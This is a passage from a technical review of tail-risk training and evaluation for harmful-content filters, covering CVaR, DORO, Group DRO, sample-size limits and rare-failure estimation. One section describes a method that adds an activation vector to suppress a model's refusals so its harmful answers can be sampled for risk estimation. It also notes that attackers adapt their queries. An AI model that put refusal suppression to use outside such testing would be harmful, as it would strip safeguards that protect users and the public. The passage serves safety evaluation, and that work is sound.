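Some of CVaR's gain may also come from flagging more comments. Yang and colleagues found that CVaR raised the calibration error from 7.8% to 32.9%, compared with 12.3% for Group DRO. A shift in scores towards 0.5 would increase the calibration error and could also move more toxic comments above the threshold. None of the four comparisons holds the false-positive rate fixed, so we can't tell how much better the CVaR models are at recognising toxicity.

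CVaR training also doesn't remove the need for group labels. Zhai et al., Liu et al. and Chen et al. all used them on validation data to choose settings or models. When Zhai et al. made these choices without group labels on the CelebA photographs, neither CVaR nor their improved version of it beat average-loss training on the worst group. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi et al. (2021) also conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. A filter's developer would therefore need validation examples labeled by class of harm, even if the training examples had no such labels.

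### Training twice

Liu and colleagues propose a simpler method, Just Train Twice. They train a first model to minimize average loss for a limited time, list the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model on the data with those examples repeated several times. On CivilComments, the second model reached 69.3% worst-group accuracy, nearly the same as Group DRO and 9 points higher than CVaR, with an average accuracy of 91.1%.

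CVaR and Liu and colleagues' method both concentrate on examples with high losses, but CVaR picks new ones at every step. On a dataset of bird photographs, Liu and colleagues found that the worst group's share of the CVaR tail varied between 1% and 10% during training. They then made their own method more like CVaR by updating its list of mistakes during training. Worst-group accuracy on the birds was 88.6% when they updated the list every 50 passes through the data, but 77.1% when they updated it every 10 passes. This is decent evidence that a constantly changing tail is part of the problem, at least for photographs.

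Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels does about as well as Group DRO on CivilComments. A classifier trained on average loss makes a disproportionate share of its mistakes on toxic comments, so repeating the misclassified comments in training may help mostly by balancing the labels.

### Mislabelled comments and DORO

Zhai and colleagues blame CVaR's poor results on outliers, especially examples with wrong labels. If crowdworkers wrongly label a polite comment as toxic, a good classifier gives it a low toxicity score and so incurs a high loss. CVaR training then puts that comment in the tail and pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer.

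They demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, the table of criminal records. Five times in a row, they trained a network on average loss and removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses. CVaR training was erratic on the original 5,049 examples but stable and accurate on the remaining 4,049. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, CVaR training got much worse, while average-loss training barely changed. The label-flipping experiment is good evidence that CVaR is sensitive to labelling errors. The removal experiment is weaker evidence, because a correctly labelled example also has a high loss if the person reoffended unexpectedly.

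Their remedy, DORO (Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization), drops the very highest losses before it takes the tail. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a batch of examples and compute their losses.
2. Sort the examples by loss and discard the top fraction $\epsilon$.
3. Compute CVaR at tail fraction $\alpha$ on the rest, and update the network to lower it.

On CivilComments, Zhai and colleagues used batches of 128 with $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 10\%$. At each step, they therefore discarded the comment with the highest loss and trained on roughly the next 13.

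On CivilComments, DORO reached 90.5% average accuracy and 68.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 89.1% and 63.9% for plain CVaR. Its worst-group accuracy was also 3.4 points higher than with average-loss training, but the 95% intervals overlap (65.9% to 70.1% for DORO, 62.1% to 67.1% for average loss). On the CelebA photographs, DORO raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2%, though average accuracy is harder to compare because the two methods used different tail fractions. Discarding the highest losses seems to help CVaR, but on CivilComments it still doesn't clearly beat the 69.2% that *WILDS* got with a smaller language model by balancing the labels.

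### What DORO might discard

DORO is risky for a misuse filter because it discards the texts with the highest losses, whether the label or the filter is wrong. Suppose a training set has the same mix as the invented test set, with 10,000 harmful texts, 20 of them about mass-casualty weapons. If the filter gives ten of those 20 very low scores, discarding the top 1% by loss removes about 100 texts, which could easily include all ten. Those ten then have no direct effect on training, so their losses may stay high and DORO may keep discarding them.

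A smaller $\epsilon$ doesn't necessarily solve this. Zhai and colleagues advise setting $\epsilon$ no lower than the share of bad examples in the data. If 2% of the labels are wrong and the mass-casualty class makes up 0.2% of the texts, $\epsilon$ should then be at least ten times the class's share.

The theory has the same limitation. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's average loss on clean data is at most

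$$\max\left\{3\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon},\ \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}\right\},$$

where $\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}$ is the CVaR after discarding, $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the mean squared loss. But a group with share $\alpha$ can never have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, whatever the training method, because otherwise it would push the mean squared loss above $\sigma^2$ by itself. With $\epsilon = 1\%$, the second term in the bound is larger than this whenever $\alpha$ is below about 9%. For a class that makes up 0.2% of the data, the bound is at least $151\sigma$, while the trivial limit is $22\sigma$. The guarantee is therefore empty for rare classes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) raises a different objection to DORO's theory, that it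 makes assumptions about the losses where robust statistics usually makes them about the data.

The CivilComments result is somewhat reassuring. DORO discarded 1% of each batch, more than the smallest group's share, and worst-group accuracy still went up. The comments in that group probably had a wide range of losses, so DORO discarded only some of them. It would be more likely to discard a new kind of weapons request that the filter consistently scores near zero.

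A developer could reduce the danger by never discarding an example that an expert has checked. Experts could also read the 100 texts that DORO discards most often, which is a manageable number. Or the developer could discard the top 1% within each class of harm, which would remove nothing from a class of 20. All these precautions require the developer to know which examples belong to the rare class, or to pay someone to identify them.

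Chen and colleagues instead discard about 4% of the training comments for having unusual words, regardless of their loss. They then train with Group DRO plus a term for the highest individual losses. This reaches 51.6% worst-group accuracy with the linear classifier, compared with 45.6% for Group DRO alone. Group DRO scored 45.3% on the same reduced data, so discarding the unusual comments doesn't explain the gain. In a misuse filter, this rule could also remove texts that should stay in the training data, because a request in code or technical jargon is likely to have unusual words.

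### Side effects of worst-group training

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, looked at what else changes when a toxicity classifier trains on groups. The study fine-tuned DistilBERT on 160,000 comments from the original Civil Comments data and compared average-loss training, fixed weights that favour rare groups, and Group DRO. The results for comments that mention white people show the pattern:

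| Test result | Average loss | Fixed group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Calibration error, all comments | 1.3% | 4.2% | 13.4% |
| AUROC, harmless comments mentioning white people against toxic comments with no identity | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| AUROC, toxic comments mentioning white people against harmless comments with no identity | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
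| Harmless comments mentioning white people with a score above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Both group methods made the classifier less likely to rank a harmless comment above a toxic one just because it mentioned white people. But they also made the classifier worse at separating toxic comments that mention white people from ordinary harmless ones, and that comparison matters more for misses. The same happened for the three other identities with enough toxic comments to measure. A group method can therefore improve a fairness score while making the classifier worse at finding some harmful content.

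The last row matters for any system that blocks automatically at high scores. A few harmless comments got extremely high scores under both group methods, even though the average score fell with fixed weights. (The test set has only 276 comments that mention white people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.)

Surana also found that Group DRO made the model's confidence a poor predictor of its errors. Under average-loss training, setting aside the 30% of comments the model was least confident about cut the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%, but under Group DRO, setting aside uncertain comments raised the error rate. This would be a serious drawback for filters that send uncertain cases to a person or a slower model. The study tested only one version of Group DRO, so other settings might avoid the problem.

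### Guard models

The worst-group results from 2020 and 2021 come from language models much smaller than today's, and larger models may have less need for tail-averse training. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), on Google's public toxicity classifier, reports that newer pretrained models had a considerably smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy than DistilBERT with Group DRO. However, it describes the worst group as the worst of eight identities. If it didn't also split those identities by label, as *WILDS* does, the comparison overstates the newer models' advantage.

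Nobody appears to have published a study that trains the same modern guard model on average loss and on CVaR, worst-class loss or severity-weighted loss, then compares how often each version misses the most dangerous content. Recent papers on guard models mostly change other things. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason before it gives a verdict. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) trains a classifier of the same size on plain cross-entropy and studies how to prove guarantees about it. *UniGuard* (2026) does change the training objective. It adds contrastive learning (which typically trains a model to represent similar examples alike) and what it calls asymmetric calibration. Removing both lowered average F1 by 13 points, so the choice of objective can matter a lot for a guard model. But F1 and calibration error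 don't show whether the model misses fewer severe harms.

A first test could use CivilComments' existing labels for severe toxicity, threats, insults, obscenity, identity attacks and sexually explicit text as classes of harm. A researcher could train one guard model on average loss, one with balanced labels and one on label CVaR, set all three to the same false-positive rate, and compare their recall on threats and severe toxicity. This would at least separate misses from false alarms, but it wouldn't show how the methods handle requests for help with weapons, which are much rarer than threats in a comment section and often polite.

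## How well can tail risk be estimated from few examples?

With only 20 test requests about mass-casualty weapons, a developer can learn that a filter is bad at catching such requests, but can't confirm that it is good at catching them. Every measure that gives heavy weight to rare, severe misses has this problem, because a handful of test items largely determines its value. Several methods can produce better estimates from a small sample, but each relies on an assumption that the sample is too small to check.

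### Twenty requests

Filter A misses 10 of the 20 mass-casualty requests in its test set. If those 20 are independent random draws from all such requests, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 27% to 73%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 385 requests.

Filter B misses 15 of the same 20, but that isn't enough to conclude that B is worse. Only the requests on which the filters differ help to compare them. The evidence against B is strongest if they differ on just five, all of which A caught and B missed. Even then, if the filters were equally good, all five differences would favor the same filter with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% cut-off.

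A perfect score on 20 requests isn't very reassuring either. A filter with a true miss rate of $p$ catches $n$ independent requests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at one-sided 95% confidence is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 20$ this is 13.9%. Solving for $n$ instead gives the number of clean results needed to rule out a given rate:

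$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A developer needs about 3,000 independent requests with no misses to show that a miss rate is below 0.1%. A method that sets the threshold to guarantee a certain recall needs just as many.

| Requests tested | Upper limit on miss rate, no misses | Upper limit, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
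| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Independence is a demanding condition. A developer could turn 20 requests into 3,000 by writing 150 paraphrases of each, but a filter that catches one paraphrase will probably catch many of the others. If the correlation between two paraphrases of the same request is 0.5, the 3,000 texts are worth only

$$\frac{3{,}000}{1 + 149 \times 0.5} \approx 40$$

independent ones. Paraphrases do carry some information, at least in tests of chatbots. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports on 25 harmless-looking rewrites of each of 309 harmful questions. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewrite.

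### How much of the data CVaR uses

Only the $\alpha n$ largest of $n$ losses enter CVaR directly, and the rest just help to locate the start of the tail. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and $B$, and $t$ is the start of the tail. At most a fraction $\alpha$ of losses exceed $t$, and none exceeds it by more than $B$, so the variance of the excess $(L-t)_+$ is at most $\alpha B^2$. CVaR divides the average excess by $\alpha$, so its standard error, ignoring the error in locating $t$, is at most

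$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha B^2}{n}} = \frac{B}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}.$$

This is what we would expect from an average over $\alpha n$ examples.

For filter A at a tail of 1%, that would mean 100 examples, but even that is too high, because ten misses contribute nearly all of the filter's CVaR of 1,010. Ten such misses in a random sample of 10,000 requests are compatible with a long-run average of 4.8 to 18.4 per 10,000, so the CVaR could be from about 490 to 1,850. The pooled false-negative rate is based on 239 misses and is much more precise, at 2.1% to 2.7%.

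However, A's mean severity of 10.1 is just as uncertain as its CVaR. The same ten misses contribute nearly all of it, and its interval runs from about 4.9 to 18.5. The uncertainty comes from counting severity, so switching from CVaR to a severity-weighted average wouldn't avoid it. With a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, by contrast, CVaR discards useful information, because every example helps determine the average.

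### Losses without a cap

*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* covers a harder case, in which losses are heavy-tailed. It assumes only that the average of $\ell^{1+\lambda}$ is at most some number $M$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the variance can be infinite. Take the classifier with the lowest CVaR on $n$ independent training examples, and compare its true CVaR with the lowest one attainable in the model family. According to the paper, with probability $1-\delta$ the difference is at most

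$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\, M^{1/(1+\lambda)} \left(\frac{d \ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)},$$

where $d$ measures how flexible the model family is and $C$ depends only on $\lambda$.

Because of the factor $1/\alpha$, smaller tails require more examples for the same guarantee. Halving the tail fraction takes four times as many examples when $\lambda = 1$ and eight times as many when $\lambda = 0.5$. The paper also proves a matching lower bound. Once $n$ is at least of the order of $1/\alpha$, no learning method can achieve a better rate, up to constants and logarithmic factors, for every distribution that meets the assumption.

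The upper bound is slightly too optimistic for plain CVaR. For one fixed filter, with $\lambda = 1$ and 95% confidence, the paper's bound allows an error of $3.8\sqrt{M}/(\alpha\sqrt{n})$. If the only nonzero loss has a 5.1% chance of appearing in the sample, the estimate is about $4.2\sqrt{M}/(\alpha\sqrt{n})$ too high when it does appear. This example doesn't affect another estimator in the paper, which caps very large losses before averaging.

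A filter's losses are not heavy-tailed if the developer uses a severity scale with a top grade $B$. The error in the estimated tail risk is then of the order of $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, so halving $\alpha$ only doubles the number of examples needed for the same error. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* restates an older bound of this kind, for losses between 0 and 1, in which $\alpha n$ takes the place of $n$. Heavy tails would matter if the developer instead estimated the deaths or costs from each miss individually, with no upper limit. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit unless the developer keeps scores away from 0 and 1.

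A very high cap helps less than this suggests. With a top severity of 10,000 and 100 requests in the tail, $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ is 1,000, about as large as filter A's CVaR.

### Robust estimates

The same paper proposes a robust estimator, a truncated median-of-means, for data in which some examples are corrupt:

1. Split the examples into blocks.
2. For a candidate $t$, compute each example's excess $(\ell - t)_+$ and cap it at a fixed level.
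3. Average the capped excesses within each block, and take the median of the block averages.
4. Choose the $t$ that minimises $t$ plus this median divided by $\alpha$.

A corrupt example affects only its own block, so the median stays reasonable as long as most blocks are clean. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of examples is corrupt, the error bound gains a term on the order of $(M\epsilon)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}/\alpha$. For filter A, $M$ is about 100,000 when $\lambda = 1$. One corrupt example in a thousand would add roughly 1,000 to the bound at a tail of 1%, which is again as much as the CVaR itself.

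Worse, the median removes the severe misses that the developer wants to measure. To withstand ten wrong labels, the method needs more than 20 blocks. A's ten missed mass-casualty requests then fall in fewer than half of the blocks, so the median block contains none of them. The estimate of A's CVaR would be at most 20 instead of 1,010. DORO can also lose such misses, because it discards the highest losses in training. The median method is also impractical for large networks because, according to the paper, its search procedure is feasible only for models with few parameters.

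### When one request changes the choice

Developers often need only to choose the better of two filters, but the paper proves that a choice based on CVaR can depend on a single example. It constructs a heavy-tailed distribution and two classifiers, one of which has a strictly lower true CVaR. In a sample of $n$ examples, adding or removing one example reverses the choice with probability at least of the order of $n^{-\lambda}/(\ln n)^2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a hundred times as much data makes this lower bound only about ten times smaller, ignoring the logarithm.

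This is an existence result with losses chosen to produce it, so it doesn't show that most comparisons are this fragile. But the invented filters have the same problem without heavy tails. At a tail of 1%, filter C has a CVaR of 918 and filter A has a CVaR of 1,010. If C missed one more mass-casualty request, its CVaR would rise to 1,018, above A's. One request out of 10,000 can therefore reverse the ranking of two filters that miss 5% and 61% of serious crimes.

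The start of the tail can be unstable too. The paper proves that this starting point is robust to small changes in the data only if enough losses lie close to it. At a tail of 0.1%, filter A's tail would start at a severity of 20 with nine mass-casualty misses and at 10,000 with eleven. CVaR would change much less, from about 9,000 to 10,000.

Choosing the best of many candidates makes its miss rate look lower than it is. If ten filters each truly missed half of all mass-casualty requests, and their errors were independent, the best of them would miss only six or seven of the 20 on average. A developer who chose that filter would need new requests to estimate its real miss rate.

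### Bounds for each class

For label CVaR, the number of examples in each class matters more than the total. Xu and colleagues prove a bound for losses between 0 and 1. It adds an allowance to the measured risk of each class $c$:

$$\frac{4kG}{\sqrt{\pi_c n}} + \frac{1}{\pi_c}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $k$ is the number of classes, $\pi_c n$ is the expected number of examples in the class, and $G$ measures the flexibility of the model family. The bound on label CVaR is the worst permitted weighting of the class risks with their allowances.

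For a class with 20 of 10,000 examples, and three classes in all, the second term alone is 7.2. Since no class risk can exceed 1, this says nothing. The proof lets chance decide how many examples each class gets. A developer who fixes those numbers, and tests a finished filter on new data, can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages. The allowance is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2 n_c}},$$

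with $n_c$ examples in class $c$. This is 0.32 for the 20 mass-casualty requests and 0.05 for the 980 serious crimes. At a tail of 1%, filter A has a measured label CVaR of 0.14 and an upper limit of 0.24. At 0.2%, where only the mass-casualty class counts, the measured value is 0.50 and the limit is 0.82.

A PAC-Bayesian bound can use the same data for training and for the guarantee. Its penalty depends on how far training moved the model from a starting point that didn't depend on those data. For risk measures over classes, including label CVaR, *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* gives the allowance

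$$\sqrt{\sum_c \pi_c\, \frac{D + \ln(2k\sqrt{n_c}/\delta)}{2\alpha n_c}},$$

where $D$ is the distance moved. If each class's weight $\pi_c$ equals its share of the data, then $\pi_c/n_c = 1/n$ for every class, so a rare class doesn't inflate the sum. The price is the $\alpha$ in the denominator. For the three classes in the example, even with $D = 0$, the allowance is 0.35 at a tail of 1% and 0.77 at 0.2%.

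The paper tested its bounds with small neural networks on four imbalanced datasets, whose rarest classes made up between 1% and 8% of the data. At tail fractions of $\alpha \le 0.3$, treating each class as a group gave a tighter bound than treating each example as its own group, and it also gave the best F1. But the bound can't guide the choice of $\alpha$, because it is always tightest at $\alpha = 1$, where the tail risk is the ordinary average over the classes.

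### Tests over thousands of groups

Testing for a tail of bad groups can take fewer examples than testing for one bad group. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* defines a group's gap as the absolute difference between its error rate and the average over groups. Any test on randomly drawn data needs at least on the order of $k/\epsilon^2$ examples to reliably detect that at least one of $k$ groups has a gap of $\epsilon$ or more. The paper's test instead distinguishes a CVaR of the gaps of zero from one of at least $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ and the tail fraction fixed, it needs at most on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ examples.

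The test estimates how much error rates vary between groups, which requires at least two examples from some groups. With $k$ groups, roughly $\sqrt{k}$ random draws produce some of these pairs, as in the birthday problem. If the tester can choose which groups to sample, the number of examples needed is on the order of $1/(\epsilon^4\alpha^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the tail fraction, and doesn't depend on $k$.

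For a filter with 14 classes of harm, the CVaR test doesn't reduce the number of examples needed. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, $1/(\epsilon^4\alpha^2)$ is a million, whereas $k/\epsilon^2$ is 1,400. The CVaR test needs fewer examples only when there are more than about 10,000 groups. A developer could have that many by combining classes of harm with languages and types of disguise.

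The CVaR of the gaps can also hide a single bad group. If one of 100 equal groups has a gap of 50 points and the others have almost none, the CVaR at a 10% tail is only about 5 points. Because the gap is an absolute value, a class that the filter catches unusually well also raises the result as much as one it misses.

### Pooling related classes

The simplest way to get more examples is to merge classes. Merging the mass-casualty requests with serious crimes gives 1,000 requests and 59 misses for filter A, a miss rate of 5.9% (interval roughly 4.5% to 7.5%). The interval is narrow because the calculation assumes both classes have the same miss rate, which is inconsistent with the data. Merging the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons classes is easier to justify, but a filter could still recognise questions about nerve agents and miss questions about evading the screening of DNA orders.

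Partial pooling combines a class's own examples with what is known about related classes, which the developer treats as a certain number of extra examples. Suppose filters usually miss about 10% of requests in similar classes, and the developer counts this as 20 examples with 2 misses. Adding the 10 misses in 20 actual requests gives 12 misses in 40, or 30%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 45%.

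The interval is much narrower than 27% to 73%, but it excludes the 50% that the developer observed. It is accurate only if the class resembles the others, and badly wrong otherwise. With 20 requests, the estimate depends as much on the weight given to the related classes as on the results. A cautious developer could let results from other classes raise the estimate for the most dangerous class but never lower it.

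### Examples that experts write

Experts can write more requests, and language models can write many more. With 3,000 varied requests and no misses, a developer could show a miss rate below 0.1% on the kind of requests those experts write. The miss rate in real traffic also depends on how common each kind of request is. A filter that misses 1% of plain weapons requests and 40% of disguised ones would miss 20.5% of a test set that is half disguised. In real traffic, it would miss about 3% if 5% of the requests were disguised, and about 36% if 90% were.

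Hard test sets can even be a poor guide to whether misbehaviour is becoming more or less common. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, though they studied chatbots rather than filters. They had a new model write the next answer in real conversations with an earlier model, then compared its rates of misbehaviour with those after release. Among kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused trouble before, did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Both figures are rough because the comparison covers at most nine kinds of content over a few releases.

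However, replaying real traffic doesn't solve the problem of rare harms. As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

Random checks are even less reliable for estimating how much a filter misses. Suppose a service handles 10 million texts a day and its filter blocks 100 requests for mass-casualty help. Reviewers read 3,000 random texts that the filter let through and find no such requests. Up to 0.1% of the texts let through, or about 10,000, could still be such requests, so the filter's false-negative rate for them could be anywhere between 0% and 99%.

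Williams and colleagues suggest sampling suspicious cases more heavily and then correcting for it. A filter's developer could have reviewers read one in 100 of the texts that score just below the threshold and one in 100,000 of the rest, and count each miss they find 100 or 100,000 times. This estimate is right on average, but reviewers would rarely find a dangerous text that the filter scores near zero, and a single one would add 100,000 misses to the estimate. A second filter that makes different mistakes would be a better guide to which low-scoring texts to read.

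Test sets written by language models may also lack the most important items, because the models can refuse to write them. For its paraphrase experiment, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used xAI's Grok-3 because it refused less often than comparable models. Grok-3 still refused to rewrite four questions, all about biosecurity, so the experiment omitted them.

### Steering towards rare failures

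Importance sampling is a systematic way to correct for biased sampling. The tester draws from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each result by its probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the sampling one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this to school mathematics questions whose details can be changed. The method learns which versions a model tends to get wrong and samples those more often. For models that fail on 0.01% to 0.1% of questions, its estimates have a relative standard error of about 1%. Ordinary sampling would need 10,000 failures to be that precise, which would take 10 million to 100 million questions.

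The method works because the tester knows the probability of every version of a question, but nobody knows how likely a user is to word a weapons request in a particular way. The search can also fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest events, so the estimate falls to zero. A developer could easily mistake an estimate of zero for a good result.

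Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, look for prompts that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They draw prompts at random, keep the worst fraction, generate variations that are at least as bad as the mildest one kept, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst 10%, and 30% of the last set passes the target level, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.3$, or 0.03%. As few as 200 answers can be enough for an estimate.

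Eshra and colleagues generate prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, so that they know the probability of each prompt. They say the results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in use. A filter's score would provide a natural series of levels, but someone would have to check that the variations with ever lower scores were still harmful.

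*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* keeps the question fixed and asks how often the model gives a harmful answer. It works as follows:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes refusals less likely.
2. Sample answers from a mixture of the unsafe and original versions, or let the unsafe version begin each answer and the original finish it.
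3. Have another model judge whether each answer is harmful.
4. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it, and average over all the answers.

A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely under the altered version than under the original counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

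This method could help test a filter that reads a chatbot's answers. To estimate how often the whole system fails on a given question, the developer would count only the harmful answers that the filter lets through. This requires access to the model's weights and a very accurate judge. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly calls one harmless answer in 1,000 harmful, the estimate will be about 11 times too high. The method also doesn't predict which questions people will ask.

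### Extrapolating to worse cases

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, can be used to estimate risks beyond the worst case in a sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it at Anthropic to predict how a model would respond to far more queries than they had tested. For each query they estimated the probability $p$ of a harmful answer and converted it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. If the scores have a tail of a common type, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to higher ones.

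In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has $p = 0.01\%$ and the worst in 1,000 has $p = 0.1\%$. The factor is then 0.75, which gives forecasts of 0.56% for the worst in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They extrapolated from at most 1,000 queries to as many as 90,000, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful answer as a stand-in. Of the forecasts for the worst query, 72% were within a factor of 10 of the truth, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some must have been far off. About a third underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did so 72% of the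 time.

That is accurate enough to decide whether to investigate a risk, but not to choose between two filters whose miss rates differ by half. A deterministic filter also has no miss probability to extrapolate for each text, since it either catches the text or misses it. The developer could instead extrapolate from the filter's scores on harmful texts to forecast the lowest score among 100,000 of them. But with only 20 texts, the ten lowest scores would be half the sample, so they would hardly represent the tail.

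The forecasts also depend on future queries coming from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when this changes, and note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also reports good predictions of the worst case on unseen queries. But its test was easy because it split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 questions at random, which put paraphrases of nearly every question on both sides of the split. If a group of attackers used a new code for weapons requests, their queries would be unlike any in the sample, and the line through the ten highest scores wouldn't predict the risk from them.

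## Would fixed weights, adjusted thresholds or separate filters do as well?

Fixed weights, adjusted thresholds or separate filters would probably do as well in most cases. A developer who can estimate how bad each kind of miss is can weight an ordinary average by those estimates, or move the threshold of a filter trained in the usual way. A separate threshold for each class of harm, or a separate filter for the most dangerous subjects, also stops a good average from hiding poor performance on one class. CVaR is most useful when nobody knows how common each kind of request will be. With any of these methods, fewer misses usually mean more false alarms, which fall mainly on people with legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

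### What CVaR adds once severity is in the loss

With the original severities of 1, 20 and 10,000, the plain average and CVaR at 1% both rank filter A ahead of filter B. Both measures also depend on the same invented severities, so CVaR seems to add only complication.

One reply to this objection is that some people are averse to catastrophe. Suppose that one filter misses an average of one mass-casualty request a year, and another misses an average of 500 requests for help with serious crime. The expected total severity of the missed requests is 10,000 a year for each filter. If misses are independent, the second filter's total hardly varies from year to year, and averages about 11,200 in the worst 1% of years. The first filter's total averages about 44,000 in its worst 1%, when four or more requests get through. A government or an insurer could reasonably care about that difference.

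An average can reproduce this preference if the developer multiplies the severity of a mass-casualty miss by about four, but the right multiplier depends on how often the filter makes such a miss. With one a year on average, the worst 1% of years would be 4.4 times as bad as the mean, and with one every ten years, about 15 times as bad. CVaR over single requests, which the training methods minimise, doesn't capture this either, because it doesn't add up a year's losses. Aversion to catastrophe is therefore a good reason to look at the tail of yearly totals, but a weaker reason to train on the tail of single requests.

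*Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) applies CVaR to the liability costs of a classifier's errors. Its case study is AI that reads mammograms, where a missed cancer that leads to litigation costs close to $1 million and a false alarm costs about $1,200. Thresholds that maximise accuracy had a CVaR 77% above the lowest possible in screening and 297% above it in diagnosis. But accuracy doesn't take costs into account, so much of this gap may come from counting costs at all rather than from using CVaR. A fairer comparison is with the threshold that minimises expected cost. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki prove that the penalty for using any other threshold grows at least with the square of its distance from the CVaR-optimal one. This applies to the expected-cost threshold too, but the penalty may be small if the two thresholds are close.

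Another reply is that the weights are uncertain, but the kind of uncertainty matters. If a developer thinks the severity of a mass-casualty miss is between 1,000 and 100,000, the worst case is 100,000 for every filter, because a higher severity can only raise the total. Planning for the worst case therefore means using 100,000 in a plain average.

Doubt about the mix of requests is different because the worst mix depends on the filter's weaknesses. If mass-casualty requests become a larger share of harmful traffic, other requests become a smaller share. CVaR and label CVaR handle this by finding the worst mix for each filter. But as Vitt and colleagues proved for linear models, the filter that minimises a coherent risk measure also minimises some ordinary weighted average. CVaR training is therefore partly a way to search for weights. A developer with only a few classes could instead try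 several sets of weights by hand and compare the miss rates for each class on validation data.

### Known costs only move the threshold

Suppose that a filter's score $p$ is an accurate probability that a text is harmful, that a miss costs $s$, and that a false alarm costs $f$. Letting the text through has an expected cost of $ps$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)f$. The filter should therefore block when

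$$p > \frac{f}{f+s}.$$

Xu and colleagues prove the same rule for class weights. If a false alarm costs 1, the threshold is 50% for everyday abuse, 4.8% for serious crime and 0.01% for mass-casualty help. For a text that could belong to any of several classes, the rule is to block when

$$\sum_c s_c\,p_c > f\,(1-p),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the text belongs to class $c$ and $s_c$ is the severity of that class. Severity comes in only at this last step. The developer can train on average loss and change the severities later without retraining.

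The weak point is the assumption that the probabilities are accurate. To use a threshold of 0.01%, the filter has to distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million, which it can't learn from 20 training examples. Even if the probabilities were accurate, the filter would block texts at the threshold that are harmless 9,999 times out of 10,000. A developer who is unwilling to block such texts either doesn't believe the severity of 10,000 or thinks a false alarm is worse than a missed insult, and it's useful to find that out before training.

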